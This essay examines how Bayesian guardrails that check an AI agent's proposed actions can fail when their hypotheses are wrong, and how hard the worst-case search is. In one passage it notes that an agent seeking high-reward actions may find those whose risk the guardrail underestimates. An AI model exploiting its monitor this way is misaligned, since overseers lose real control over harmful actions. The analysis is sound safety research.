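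A reader of the irreflexivity argument objected that learning doesn't always require simulation. Suppose an unknown function is one of two possibilities. Given a network of points, the first returns the size of the largest group in which every pair is linked, and the second returns the size of the largest group in which no pair is linked. Both are very hard to calculate for large networks, but a learner can tell them apart by asking about a single network in which every pair is linked. If that network has a hundred points, the first function returns 100 and the second returns 1. Someone replying in the same discussion accepted the example but called such cases contrived. A practical list of hypotheses would have to be possible to write down, feasible to learn from and broad enough to include an exact description of the universe, and it is very hard to see how one list could be all three.

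### Checking the assumption

The forum post *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that nobody can check realizability without first solving the safety problem the guarantee was meant to solve. A developer would have to show that the list contains a theory that models the world correctly at the level of detail relevant to harm. For a system with open-ended tasks, the post argues, this amounts to showing that the system's world model is adequate, which is the original safety problem.

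The argument is strong for open-ended tasks but weaker for narrow ones. Showing that a list contains a good theory is easier than finding out which theory is good. The programmers of the restaurant simulation knew that one of their 531,441 models was right without knowing which, and that was enough for the theorem to be useful. An engineer might make a similar case for a pump or a thermostat, but nobody knows how to make it for an agent with internet access.

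The newer safety case for Scientist AI leaves the same question open. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that systematically hides danger. They measure danger by the ideal Bayesian posterior rather than by the truth, and they acknowledge that this posterior can be mistaken if the theories are wrong, there is too little data or the prior is bad. Their theorems do not settle whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards. If every theory on the list understates a danger, even a perfectly honest predictor will understate it.

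The forum post also says that the guardrail's guarantee has no approximate fallback and fails entirely if the list omits the true theory. That is true of the theorems as stated, but Bengio and colleagues mention a partial fallback in a remark.

### The closest theory on the list

The fallback relies on relative entropy, which measures how badly a theory predicts data from a given source. For a true theory τ* and another theory τ, the formula is:

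D(τ* ‖ τ) = the sum over all possible observations z of p*(z) × ln[p*(z) ÷ p(z)]

Here p*(z) is the true probability of z, p(z) is the probability that τ gives it, and ln is the natural logarithm. The result is zero if the two theories agree about everything and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats, and each nat reduces a theory's probability relative to the truth by a factor of about 2.7. For example, if a coin is fair and a theory gives heads a probability of 60%, the relative entropy is about 0.02 nats per flip. After a hundred flips, the theory's relative probability has typically fallen by a factor of almost 8.

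For two false theories A and B, the logarithm of A's posterior divided by B's changes on average by D(τ* ‖ B) − D(τ* ‖ A) with each observation, where D(τ* ‖ X) is the relative entropy from the true theory τ* to X. The odds therefore shift over time toward the theory with the smaller relative entropy. Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is missing, the posterior concentrates on the theories with the smallest relative entropy to it, which serve as the best available substitutes.

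This requires independent draws from a fixed source. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives two examples in which an observer wrongly assumes that a coin has some fixed bias. In the first, the coin alternates strictly between heads and tails, and the observer's forecast settles at 1/2, the best any fixed bias can do. In the second, the coin lands heads once, then tails twice, then heads four times, then tails eight times, and so on. At the end of each run, the observer assigns a probability of about 2/3 to the side that will not appear at all in the next run. The forecast for heads keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3 and does not improve with more data.

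Even with independent data, when the guardrail accepts an action, the guarantee is only that the harm probability under the closest theory is at most C. The true harm probability may be higher. This guarantee is useful only if a theory that predicts most observations well also predicts harm well.

### A rare danger

Suppose one file deletion in 10,000 happens while a backup is running, and such a deletion destroys the backup 1% of the time. The guardrail has two theories with equal priors. Theory A gives the correct risk during backups but has a small flaw elsewhere that loses it 0.001 nats per observation, about as much as it would lose by assigning a probability of 52.2% to a trivial event that happens half the time. Theory B is perfect elsewhere but puts the risk during backups at one in a million.

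| | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm probability during a backup (truth: 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Relative entropy per deletion during a backup | 0 | 0.082 nats |
| Relative entropy per deletion at other times | 0.001 nats | 0 |
| Average over all deletions | 0.001 nats | 0.000008 nats |

B is seriously wrong about backups, but this affects so few observations that B is much closer to the truth on average than A. After 10,000 observations, B is typically about 20,000 times more probable than A. But B understates the risk during backups by a factor of 10,000, so at C = 0.001 the guardrail approves deletions with ten times the permitted risk.

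A lower plausibility cut-off only postpones the error. With α at 0.005, the alpha rule typically drops theory A after about 5,300 observations, as does the posterior-to-prior rule with δ at 0.01. An α of 8 × 10⁻³³, which was small enough for a true theory of 100 bits, keeps A only until about 75,000 observations. The first destroyed backup comes after a million observations on average. It multiplies A's odds by 10,000, but A loses that gain within about 9,200 ordinary observations.

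When the list included the true theory, more data had only a small chance of pushing that theory's probability below its floor. Theory A has no such floor because it isn't true, so a longer record makes the guardrail more confident in the wrong answer.

A designer could avoid the problem here by writing theories in separate parts. Combining A's account of backups with B's account of everything else gives a theory that is exactly right. The guardrail could also judge each account of backups only by what happens during backups. But the designer must know in advance which parts to separate, and the evidence would still arrive slowly, because on average only one backup is destroyed for every hundred deletions during backups, or every million deletions overall.

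### Adding a margin

Another remedy is to allow for error in every theory. Distributionally robust methods surround each theory with a neighbourhood of similar ones and plan for the worst of them. Hansen and Sargent's macroeconomic planner did this with models that were barely distinguishable by a statistical test. A guardrail would use the highest harm probability in the neighbourhoods of its plausible theories. The true theory then doesn't have to be on the list, as long as it is in the neighbourhood of a plausible one.

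The simplest version adds a fixed margin to every harm probability. The margin would have to be about 0.01 to correct theory B's estimate. Every action's worst plausible harm probability would then be at least 0.01, so at C = 0.001 the guardrail would block everything, including harmless deletions.

A margin on the whole stream of observations looks much cheaper. The total variation distance between two theories is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. B's error about harm affects one observation in 10,000 and changes its probabilities by 0.01, so the total variation distance between B and the truth is only about one in a million. But a neighbourhood of that size allows much larger errors in rare situations than in common ones:

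| Share of all observations | Largest rise in harm probability that the neighbourhood allows |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1 in a million or fewer | Up to certain harm |

The neighbourhood corrects B's estimate but rules out every action that is new or nearly new, because a theory can be close to the truth overall and still be badly wrong about a situation that almost never occurs. Other methods give guarantees whose error grows with the distance between the real environment and the best model. Appel and Kosoy object that these methods typically need a model that is accurate everywhere, while realistic models are often accurate only in particular regions. They also criticise most work on robust planning for assuming that the agent trains on the model at the centre of the neighbourhood. That assumption suits a robot that trains in a simulator and then works in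 a real factory, but only if an accurate simulator exists.

The width of the margin also needs a justification. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) proposes inferring a credal set from several training sets, using the variation between them to indicate how much the source of the data changes. It also derives error bounds both with and without realizability. A guardrail's designers could then measure the margin instead of guessing it, provided that future conditions differ from past ones in similar ways. For example, records from ten offices operating normally would still give little idea of how an office behaves during a cyberattack.

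### Learning more slowly

Theory A lost because the guardrail treated tiny prediction errors as real evidence and let them accumulate. A tempered posterior reduces the weight of the data by raising each likelihood to a power η (eta) between 0 and 1:

Tempered posterior of τ = P(τ) × P(D | τ)^η, rescaled so that the total is 1

With η at 0.1, ten observations count as much as one does in ordinary updating. The statistician Peter Grünwald has advocated this approach for models that are wrong. In experiments with simple regression models, Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen found that the ordinary posterior could concentrate on worse and worse models as data accumulated, and that a lower η prevented this. Their results also suggest that the fallback to the closest theory may fail when the list is large or infinite, because an ordinary posterior may not settle on that theory.

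Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson proposed a coarsened posterior. Because the theories are only approximations, it updates on how probable each theory makes data close to those observed, rather than the exact data as in ordinary Bayesian updating. One convenient version amounts to tempering with η = K ÷ (K + n), where n is the number of observations and K is a number that the designer chooses. However many observations arrive, together they never count for more than K observations would in ordinary updating.

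The two methods treat the backup example very differently:

| Observations | Typical lead of theory B, ordinary posterior | Tempered, η = 0.1 | Coarsened, K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20,000 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 100,000 | 10⁴³ to 1 | 20,000 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 × 10⁴³⁰ to 1 | 10⁴³ to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |

Tempering with a fixed η only makes the mistake take ten times as long. The coarsened posterior permanently keeps theory A's probability at about 27%, so an alpha rule at 0.05 would always consider theory A's warning about backups.

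If the true theory is on the list after all, both methods preserve the earlier guarantee. A theory's tempered posterior can't fall below its ordinary posterior or its prior, whichever is smaller. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's tempered posterior never falls below δ times its prior.

The drawback is that the guardrail can no longer learn small differences between theories. Suppose an action is harmless and a rival theory gives it a one-in-a-thousand risk of harm. Each harmless trial provides 0.001 nats of evidence against that theory. With K at 1,000, even a billion harmless trials would reduce the theory's relative probability by a factor of only 2.7. If the theory gave the action a 1% risk instead, its relative probability could fall by a factor of about 23,000. K therefore sets the smallest risk that harmless trials can rule out, and a guardrail for catastrophic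 actions may need to rule out risks far below one in a thousand.

Coarsening also saved theory A only because A's flaw was tiny. If A lost 0.02 nats per observation instead of 0.001, B's lead would grow to about 500 million to 1 even with K at 1,000. The designer must choose K without knowing how wrong the most useful theory is about everything else.

### A hypothesis for everything else

A guardrail could also include an explicit hypothesis that none of the listed theories is true, which philosophers of science call the catch-all hypothesis. Giving this hypothesis a prior, such as 5%, is easy. But Bayes' rule also requires the probability of the data under the hypothesis, and "something else is going on" does not predict anything in particular.

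The designer could have the catch-all assign a probability of 1/2 to every yes-or-no log entry. If a listed theory correctly gives each entry a 90% chance of going one way, the catch-all's probability relative to that theory's falls by a factor of about 10¹⁶ over a hundred entries. The catch-all would regain probability only if all the listed theories predicted worse than a coin toss. Theory B predicts ordinary deletions perfectly, so the catch-all's probability would be negligible long before the first backup was destroyed.

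A fixed weight for the catch-all avoids this, but the catch-all still needs a harm probability. If that probability is 1, a worst-case rule that includes the catch-all rejects every action. If it equals the average of the listed theories, adding the catch-all doesn't change the average. A figure in between could come from experience, such as how often unexpected situations have been harmful. But past surprises may not be a good guide to new ones, especially for an agent that can do things nobody has tried.

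Averaging handles the catch-all better than a worst-case rule does. With a fixed weight of 2% and a harm probability of 1, the catch-all adds 0.02 to the average harm probability of every action, so the guardrail still ranks actions by what the listed theories predict. But as in Eslamimehr's design, the guardrail can't enforce a harm threshold below the catch-all's weight.

The catch-all hypothesis might be more useful for detecting that the listed theories fit badly than for explaining the data. If every listed theory predicts one error a day and the log records fifty, the guardrail can stop and ask for help without explaining the errors. But someone has to choose which kinds of misfit it checks for. For example, every sequence of twenty fair coin flips has the same probability, about one in a million, so strict alternation looks suspicious only if the guardrail checks something besides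 the likelihood, such as the number of switches between heads and tails. The check can also come too late. In the backup example, the guardrail would detect the misfit only after the first backup was lost.

### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

All these repairs start from complete theories and then allow for their errors. Infra-Bayesianism, which grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's research agenda for AI alignment, does not require hypotheses to be complete. For each action, a hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, so it can make a firm prediction about one part of the world and leave another part open. A hypothesis is true if the real probabilities always stay within its credal sets, even if they change from day to day or depend on the agent's earlier actions.

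Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, uses this decision rule:

Choose the action a with the largest value of [the lowest expected reward of a under any distribution in the credal set]

The rule is also called maximin, because it maximises a minimum. Kosoy illustrates it with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from a chosen urn is the chosen colour. People usually value both colours equally but prefer to bet on the first urn. No single probability for the second urn explains this, because the values of its two bets would add up to $100, so if they were equal, each would be worth $50, the same as a bet on the first urn. But if the credal set allows any chance of red from 30% to 70%, each bet on the second urn has a worst-case value of $30, while each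 bet on the first is still worth $50. A player can also ensure a 50% chance of winning, whatever the second urn contains, by tossing a fair coin to choose the colour.

In a second example, from *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an opponent exploits a gap in a player's model. A predictor called Omega has two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. Omega asks Bob one of them, and Bob can bet on his answer, winning $1.10 if he is right and losing $1 if he is wrong. Bob assumes that Omega's choice of question has nothing to do with which answers he would get wrong, so the bet looks favourable to him. But Omega predicts Bob's answers and picks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses an average of $0.475 per bet. An infra-Bayesian player makes no assumption about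 how Omega chooses, finds that every bet has a negative expected value in the worst case, and declines.

A guardrail that checks an agent's proposals could be in Bob's position. Even if its risk estimates are right on average over all possible actions, an agent that searches for high-reward actions that pass the check may keep finding the ones whose risk the guardrail underestimates.

Incomplete hypotheses also help with the backup example. Theory A was false because of a trivial flaw, but a hypothesis limited to the claim "deleting a file during a backup destroys the backup 1% of the time" is exactly true. It makes no predictions about anything else, so ordinary deletions are never evidence against it. Realizability becomes much easier to satisfy, because the list needs only one true partial description that is informative enough to be useful.

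The same freedom allows the hypothesis "anything can happen", which is always true, so no data can refute it. It can serve as a catch-all without an invented likelihood or harm probability, because its credal set contains every distribution. But its worst-case harm probability is 1 for every action. A guardrail that uses the worst case across all its hypotheses would therefore have to leave it out, along with any other hypothesis that constrains harm too little. The designer then has to assume that some more informative hypothesis is true, and that hypothesis might still need an impractical amount of detail to limit harm in the open world.

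### What the regret bounds promise

A learner doesn't know at the start which hypothesis is true. Its regret measures the cost of this ignorance:

Regret after N rounds = N × V* − the learner's expected total reward

V* is the highest reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis. In one of Kosoy's examples, a city sets its traffic lights each day. Residents make a fixed average number of trips, but nobody can predict how they will split them between the beach and the cinema. The learner has to discover that average, and its reward is compared with what an agent could guarantee if it knew the average but not the split.

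Kosoy gives an algorithm whose regret grows roughly as the square root of N, for hypotheses that linear equations can describe. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, by a factor of about ten for every hundredfold increase in N. No algorithm can do better than the square root in general, but regret grows only about as fast as the logarithm of N if the hypotheses are well separated. Hypotheses are well separated if, whenever one recommends an action that would be a mistake under a less optimistic one, the two predict clearly different results for that action.

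The restriction to equations matters for a guardrail because safety claims are often inequalities, such as "the risk is at most 1%". Kosoy constructs a family of hypotheses that are close to inequalities and proves that learning can be much slower for this family. With 21 dimensions, regret grows roughly as N to the power 0.9, so increasing N a hundredfold reduces the average regret per round by a factor of only about 1.6.

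Appel and Kosoy improved the bounds. For the linear case, they reduced the dependence on the number of dimensions of the hypothesis space from its square to the number itself. They also covered tasks with several steps per episode, where earlier work had a bound that grew as T^(2/3) for T episodes. Theirs is:

Regret ≤ roughly H × √(S³ × A × T)

H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The exponent of T has dropped from 2/3 to 1/2, which reduces the factor involving T from 10,000 to 1,000 for a million episodes.

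Their estimation method works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who bets against the market's forecasts when they contradict that hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, its bettor reliably profits as long as the forecasts are far from it. The total amount of money is fixed, so the bettor can't keep winning, and the forecasts must eventually agree with the hypothesis. But forecasts can agree with a true hypothesis and still be too high. For example, if the hypothesis is that an action earns at least 0.7, and the action always earns 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 never contradicts the hypothesis. They therefore add a pessimistic bettor who profits when forecasts are too high.

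Their algorithms are not computationally efficient. But Kosoy and Pathak found a special case in which a learner achieves square-root regret in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In this case, rewards must be linear, actions and outcomes must fill a ball-shaped region, and hypotheses must consist of linear equations. They also proved that several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method can solve them unless P = NP.

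A system can have low regret and still be unsafe. Over a million rounds, a regret bound of √N would still allow about a thousand rounds with the worst possible reward, even ignoring constant factors, which are often large. That may be acceptable for a system that controls traffic lights but not for one that can wipe servers. The bounds also assume that no round or episode does permanent damage that carries over to the next.

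The learners are cautious only within each hypothesis. Kosoy's algorithm is optimistic when choosing between hypotheses, because it acts on the surviving one with the highest guaranteed reward. If that hypothesis is wrong, the results will show it, and the learner can discard it. If the hypotheses were "disused" and "tripwire", the algorithm would delete the folder to find out whether the server survives. A guardrail would have to act on the least favourable surviving hypothesis instead, and these regret bounds do not cover such a learner.

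## Finding the worst plausible hypothesis in practice

In the examples so far, the guardrail could find the least favourable surviving theory by reading down a short table. With a realistic list, it has to estimate the posterior and then search the credible theories for the one that gives the proposed action the highest harm probability. It can do most of the estimation before the agent proposes anything, but it has to repeat the search for each action, because a theory that predicts disaster from deleting a folder may predict no harm from sending an email.

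Bengio and colleagues list the two computations as separate open problems. For both, they suggest amortised inference, which means doing the heavy computation once, to train a neural network that can then answer quickly.

Once a guardrail has written down a theory, it can often easily calculate the theory's relative weight by multiplying its prior by its likelihood. The alpha rule compares that weight with the combined weight of the theory and all those ranked above it. If the guardrail has found only some of the higher-ranked theories, the combined weight comes out too low and the test may admit extra theories, which makes the guardrail more cautious. The dangerous mistake is to miss an alarming theory entirely, because the guardrail then never tests it.

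### How many theories there are to check

The simplest search draws theories at random in proportion to their posteriors and checks each one. If a theory has posterior p, the chance that n independent draws all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the number of draws needed:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), or about 3 ÷ p

| Posterior of the alarming theory | Draws needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
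|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 |
| 0.00001 | 300,000 |
| 8 × 10⁻³³ | 4 × 10³² |

The last row uses the cut-off that the alpha rule needed for a true theory 100 bits long.

The guardrail could instead try to list the whole plausible set. The alpha set contains at most 1/α theories, and Bengio and colleagues' proof that it is finite gives a tighter limit if one theory holds much of the posterior. Let Sₙ be the combined posterior of the top n theories and p₁ the posterior of the most probable one.

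1. If the nth theory passes the alpha test, it holds at least a fraction α of Sₙ. The theories above it therefore hold at most (1 − α) × Sₙ.
2. So each new member multiplies the running total by at least 1 ÷ (1 − α).
3. The total starts at p₁ and can't exceed 1, which leaves room for at most about ln(1/p₁) ÷ α theories.

With α at 10⁻⁵ and p₁ at 0.5, the limit is about 69,000. Because the theories are ranked by posterior, every theory in the set has at least the posterior of the last one. This lowers the limit to about (1 − p₁) ÷ α theories after the first, or 50,000 here. A set can be that large, for example if one theory holds half the posterior and 50,000 others share the rest equally.

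A computer could check 50,000 simple theories for each action. If each theory were a simulation that took one second to run, checking one action would take about 14 hours. With α at 8 × 10⁻³³, the set could hold about 6 × 10³¹ theories. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need more than 100,000 times the age of the universe.

The total-weight rule, which adds up the posteriors of all the dangerous theories, is easier to apply by sampling. If those theories together held more than 1% of the posterior, 300 draws would have at least a 95% chance of including one, whether there was one dangerous theory or a thousand variants. Finding one particular variant with a posterior of 0.00001 would take 300,000 draws for the same chance. But if the designer sets ε as low as α has to be, the total-weight rule also needs a huge number of draws.

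### When the worst case is hard to compute

A guardrail doesn't have to check theories one at a time if they have a structure that a computer can exploit. However, in two well-studied families of models, finding the worst case is NP-hard.

One family is credal networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect variables, and each variable has a table of probabilities that depends on the variables pointing to it. A credal network replaces the probabilities in these tables with credal sets. If a network has 100 uncertain entries with two extreme settings each, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, and any of them could be the worst. In a Bayesian network, a program can usually take a shortcut by eliminating the variables one by one and keeping the intermediate results small. *CREPO* (2021) explains that this stops working in a credal network because the program has to repeat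 each step for every element of the credal sets involved.

The difficulty depends on the shape of the network and on what "independent" means when probabilities are uncertain. Under strong independence, two variables are independent in every extreme distribution of the credal set. Under epistemic irrelevance, which is weaker, learning one variable doesn't change the range of probabilities for the other. Mauá, de Campos and colleagues (2013), in *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks*, collected the known results and added several of their own:

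| Network | Strong independence | Epistemic irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of hidden states with noisy readings, predicting the last state | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Tree, where each variable has at most one parent | NP-hard, even with three values per variable | Polynomial |
| At most one path between any two variables | NP-hard, but polynomial if all variables are yes-or-no | NP-hard |
| Several paths between variables | NP^PP-hard | NP^PP-hard |

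NP^PP is a class of problems that combine a search with a count, and it includes everything in NP. *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assesments* (2012) places the general problem under strong independence exactly in this class. Also under strong independence, an efficient approximation exists if the network's diagram is not too tangled and each variable has few values.

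Choosing the easier definition can change the answer. Suppose an action is safe only if two switches are in the same position, and each switch is off with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5. A calculation in Mauá and colleagues' paper gives the lowest probability that the switches match as 1/2 under strong independence and 5/11 under epistemic irrelevance. The worst plausible harm probability is therefore 0.5 under the first definition and about 0.55 under the second.

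The other family is robust planning. A Markov decision process describes a task as a set of states, with probabilities for moving between them that depend on the agent's actions. A robust planner has a set of possible transition probabilities and asks how badly a plan could turn out. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that this is NP-hard for general convex sets, even if the plan is fixed and the planner only has to evaluate it. The proof, adapted from work by Joel Goh and colleagues, converts a route-finding puzzle into a worst-case calculation:

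1. Take a map of places joined by one-way roads. One place pays a reward at every visit, and later rewards count for less.
2. The uncertain transitions may use only these roads. The probabilities of leaving each place add up to 1, and so do the probabilities of arriving there.
3. Under these limits, the average time between visits to the paying place is at most the number of places.
4. The plan's return therefore reaches its lowest conceivable value only if some round trip visits every place exactly once.
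5. A fast method for finding the worst case would also reveal whether such a trip exists, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

Approximating the answer is also hard. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) states that, unless P = NP, no algorithm for sets defined by linear inequalities can get within any chosen error in time polynomial in the problem size and the number of digits of accuracy. But the known proof uses many linear constraints, so it does not cover the sets with a single global constraint that *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies.

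The problem becomes easy if the uncertainty is independent across states, because a computer can find the worst case one state at a time. A small link between the uncertainties in different states can make it hard again. Grand-Clément gives a proof, found by ChatGPT, that the problem is NP-hard even if the same unknown distribution determines the next state everywhere, provided that rewards depend on the next state. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, it is easy.

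A guardrail's theories usually link what happens in one state to what happens in others. In the folder example, the payroll job runs on one day in every thirty. A planner that treated the days as independent could assume a payroll run every day, which is worse than any of the actual theories predicts. Assuming independence makes the calculation fast and errs on the side of caution, but it makes worst-case guardrails even more overcautious than they already are.

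NP-hardness also doesn't mean that every instance is difficult. Many of the instances a guardrail has to solve may be easy, though its designer can't count on that.

### A case with an exact answer

In some control engineering problems, a short formula gives the worst case. Leung and Paré (2025), in *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions*, study machines that store and exchange energy, such as springs and robot arms. They assume the designer knows how the parts connect but has to learn the energy function from data. They learn it with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives an estimate and a margin of error at every point.

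Their safety filter changes the controller's commands as little as possible while keeping the machine within its limits. At each moment, the plausible set is an ellipsoid of possible motions. The filter needs to know how fast the safety margin could shrink, and this depends linearly on the motion. A linear function has its lowest value on an ellipsoid at a point that algebra can locate exactly:

worst-case change in the margin = expected change − λ × standard deviation of the change

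λ (lambda) sets the size of the ellipsoid. By their formula, λ² = 2 × ln(1/η), where η is the posterior probability left outside at a given point. λ is about 2.4 when η is 0.05 and about 12.3 when η is 10⁻³³. The filter could therefore cover theories more than 31 orders of magnitude less probable with a margin only five times as wide and no extra computing, while random sampling would need over 10³¹ times as many draws. At such extremes, however, the answer depends entirely on whether the errors follow the assumed bell curve.

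Leung and Paré tested the filter on a simulated weight on a spring, using 25 noisy observations. Without the filter, the controller would break limits on position and energy. The filter kept the weight within both limits. They then repeated the whole process many times with 20 observations per trial. The rate of violations rose with the risk they allowed and fell as they added data. It matched the predicted rate less closely when the allowed risk was small, the range that matters most for catastrophic harm.

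The calculation was possible because known physics reduced the theories to one smooth family and harm to a few simple limits. Theories about a company's file servers have no such common form. "Tripwire" differs from "disused" by more than a slight variation, so an ellipsoid around "disused" would not include it.

### Networks that learn to sample theories

Where there is no formula, a guardrail's designers can train a network to produce plausible theories. Bengio and colleagues cite earlier work with GFlowNets (generative flow networks), which build an object in steps. To build a causal graph, whose arrows show which variables directly affect others, the network starts with no arrows, adds them one at a time and determines when to stop.

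*From topology learning to graph generation* (2026) describes how this produces samples from a posterior. Each finished graph has a reward equal to its prior times its likelihood. Training adjusts the network until its chance of building each graph is proportional to that graph's reward. This doesn't require adding up the rewards of all possible graphs, and the trained network can produce new samples quickly.

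A GFlowNet learns from the graphs it builds, so it gets little feedback about kinds of graph it almost never builds, even if their reward is high, as Raykov and Veiga (2026) explain in *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets*. They improved the training by measuring each update by how much it changes the sampler's behaviour. In their tests, which included learning causal graphs from real protein measurements, this could bring the sampler closer to the target distribution than standard training did. However, their method still learns from the sampler's own graphs. Other researchers instead train a second network to explore regions where the first makes large errors.

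Nikzad, Zhilkin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Bayesian DAG Sampling*, tested a GFlowNet against exact answers, which other algorithms can calculate for up to about twenty variables. They trained it for 100,000 steps at its default settings and drew 1,000 graphs in each of five runs:

| Variables | Possible graphs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | About 8 × 10¹¹ | Good estimates in the best runs only |
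| 11 | About 3 × 10²² | Poor estimates even in the best runs |
| 17 or more | Over 10⁵⁰ | No progress after 12 hours |

Nikzad and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and a specialist might have tuned the GFlowNet better. But GFlowNet researchers' own tests can be even smaller. *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* (2026) includes a test with five variables, which have only 29,281 possible graphs.

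The rival method is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. It starts with one graph and repeatedly changes it, often by adding, removing or reversing a single arrow. The rules for accepting changes ensure that, in the long run, it visits each graph in proportion to the graph's posterior probability. On networks with 56 variables and with more than 200, five separate runs gave very similar results, while runs of an older sampler often got stuck in different places.

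These tests measured how well each method estimated the probability of individual arrows, which is an average over many graphs. Finding one rare graph is much harder. In the small tests, the Markov chain methods collected 100,000 graphs per run. Even if these were independent draws, they would have a 37% chance of missing a graph with a posterior probability of 0.00001. The 1,000 graphs from the GFlowNet would have a 99% chance of missing it.

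Nikzad and colleagues also prove a limit on the error from one of their shortcuts. Before sampling, the program discards unlikely combinations of direct causes for each variable. For the 56-variable network, it kept only 0.09% of the combinations, but their theorem shows that discarding the rest can change the posterior probability of any group of graphs by at most about 0.2%. A guardrail that used the total-weight rule could add this 0.2% to its estimate to allow for the error. The correction doesn't help a worst-case rule, because the most alarming graph may have been discarded.

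### Aiming the search at danger

Sampling by posterior alone spends most draws on theories that predict no harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest a lower sampling temperature, which makes the sampler favour high scores more strongly. For the product rule, the score is the posterior times the harm probability, and temperature T works like this:

probability of drawing τ ∝ [P(τ | D) × P(H = 1 | x, τ, D)]^(1/T)

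In the earlier example with six theories, theory 5 had a posterior of 0.009 and a harm probability of 0.9. Aiming the search makes it much easier to find:

| Sampling method | Chance that a draw is theory 5 |
|---|---|
| By posterior only | 0.9% |
| By the product, T = 1 | 61% |
| By the product, T = 0.5 | 91% |
| By the product, T = 0.25 | 99.6% |

As T approaches zero, the sampler almost always picks the theory with the largest product. To apply the alpha rule, the sampler would have to score theories by harm probability alone and reject those that fail the plausibility test.

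The computer can calculate every score when there are only six theories, but with a vast number it has to search by moving from one theory to a similar one. At a low temperature, it is unlikely to accept a step that lowers the score, so it can get stuck at the first peak in the scores and miss a higher one. Annealing reduces this risk by starting at a high temperature and lowering it slowly. But a theory like "tripwire" may have no similar theories that are partly alarming, so the scores would not guide the search towards it.

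*Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) used a GFlowNet with an adjustable temperature on a set of protein measurements, the same 11-variable problem on which Nikzad and colleagues got poor results. Its score measured only how well each graph fitted the data, with a penalty for complexity. Adjusting the temperature helps a guardrail only if the score also includes harm. Without harm in the score, lowering the temperature would make the search worse, because the sampler would concentrate on the best-fitting graphs and draw improbable ones even less often.

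### A few networks in place of the whole set

Many systems avoid the search by training an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task from different starting points or different samples of the data. The guardrail treats the highest harm probability in the group as the worst case. A credal neural network gives a lower and an upper probability for each outcome, either directly or by combining several networks.

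This is fast, but the ensemble is small. Suppose theories with 1% of the posterior put an action's risk at 90%, and all the others put it at 0.1%. Twenty independent draws have an 18% chance of including one of the alarming theories, and a hundred have a 63% chance. If none is included, the ensemble's worst case is 0.1%. Real networks often do worse than independent draws because they share a design and training data, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

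Designers can make the members differ on purpose, as Löhr and colleagues did with their twenty networks. A guardrail's designer could likewise set some networks to predict at the start that an action is harmful, then see whether the data change their predictions. Yet even Löhr and colleagues' very wide ranges missed the human answers in 15% to 25% of cases, depending on the data. A guardrail's designer could not measure the failure rate, because nobody has labels for disasters that have not happened.

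### Estimating very small probabilities

The clearest measurements of how well a search can find rare trouble come from research on language models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used three small models, with one, two and four layers, to test methods for estimating how often random inputs from a specified source would lead a model to rank a particular rare word, or piece of a word, as the most likely to come next. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured these by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. With so few runs, random sampling would usually miss the target.

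Two of their methods use importance sampling, which searches for inputs that trigger the target and then weights the results to correct for the search. If the search makes an input a thousand times more common than it normally is, each occurrence counts as a thousandth. One version is very similar to low-temperature sampling, since it changes the input one piece at a time and favours changes that raise the model's score for the target.

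Another method doesn't need to find a triggering input. It records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target. Overall, importance sampling did better than this kind of extrapolation, and both beat random sampling. But Wu and Hilton warn that importance sampling will probably fail when triggering inputs are hard to find.

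A follow-up by Parulekar and Liu (2026), *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, examined how the methods fail. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often found no triggering input and so estimated the probability as exactly zero. The recombination method tended to overestimate, because two parts can be uncorrelated without being independent. Parulekar and Liu proposed a method that reaches the rare event in stages. For example, nine stages that each have a one-in-ten chance give a probability of one in a billion, and a moderate number of samples is enough to estimate each stage.

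If over- and underestimates count about equally, their method beat recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. If underestimates count much more heavily, recombination can do better because its errors are mostly overestimates. The second weighting is probably better for a guardrail, since an estimate of zero is the worst error it can make.

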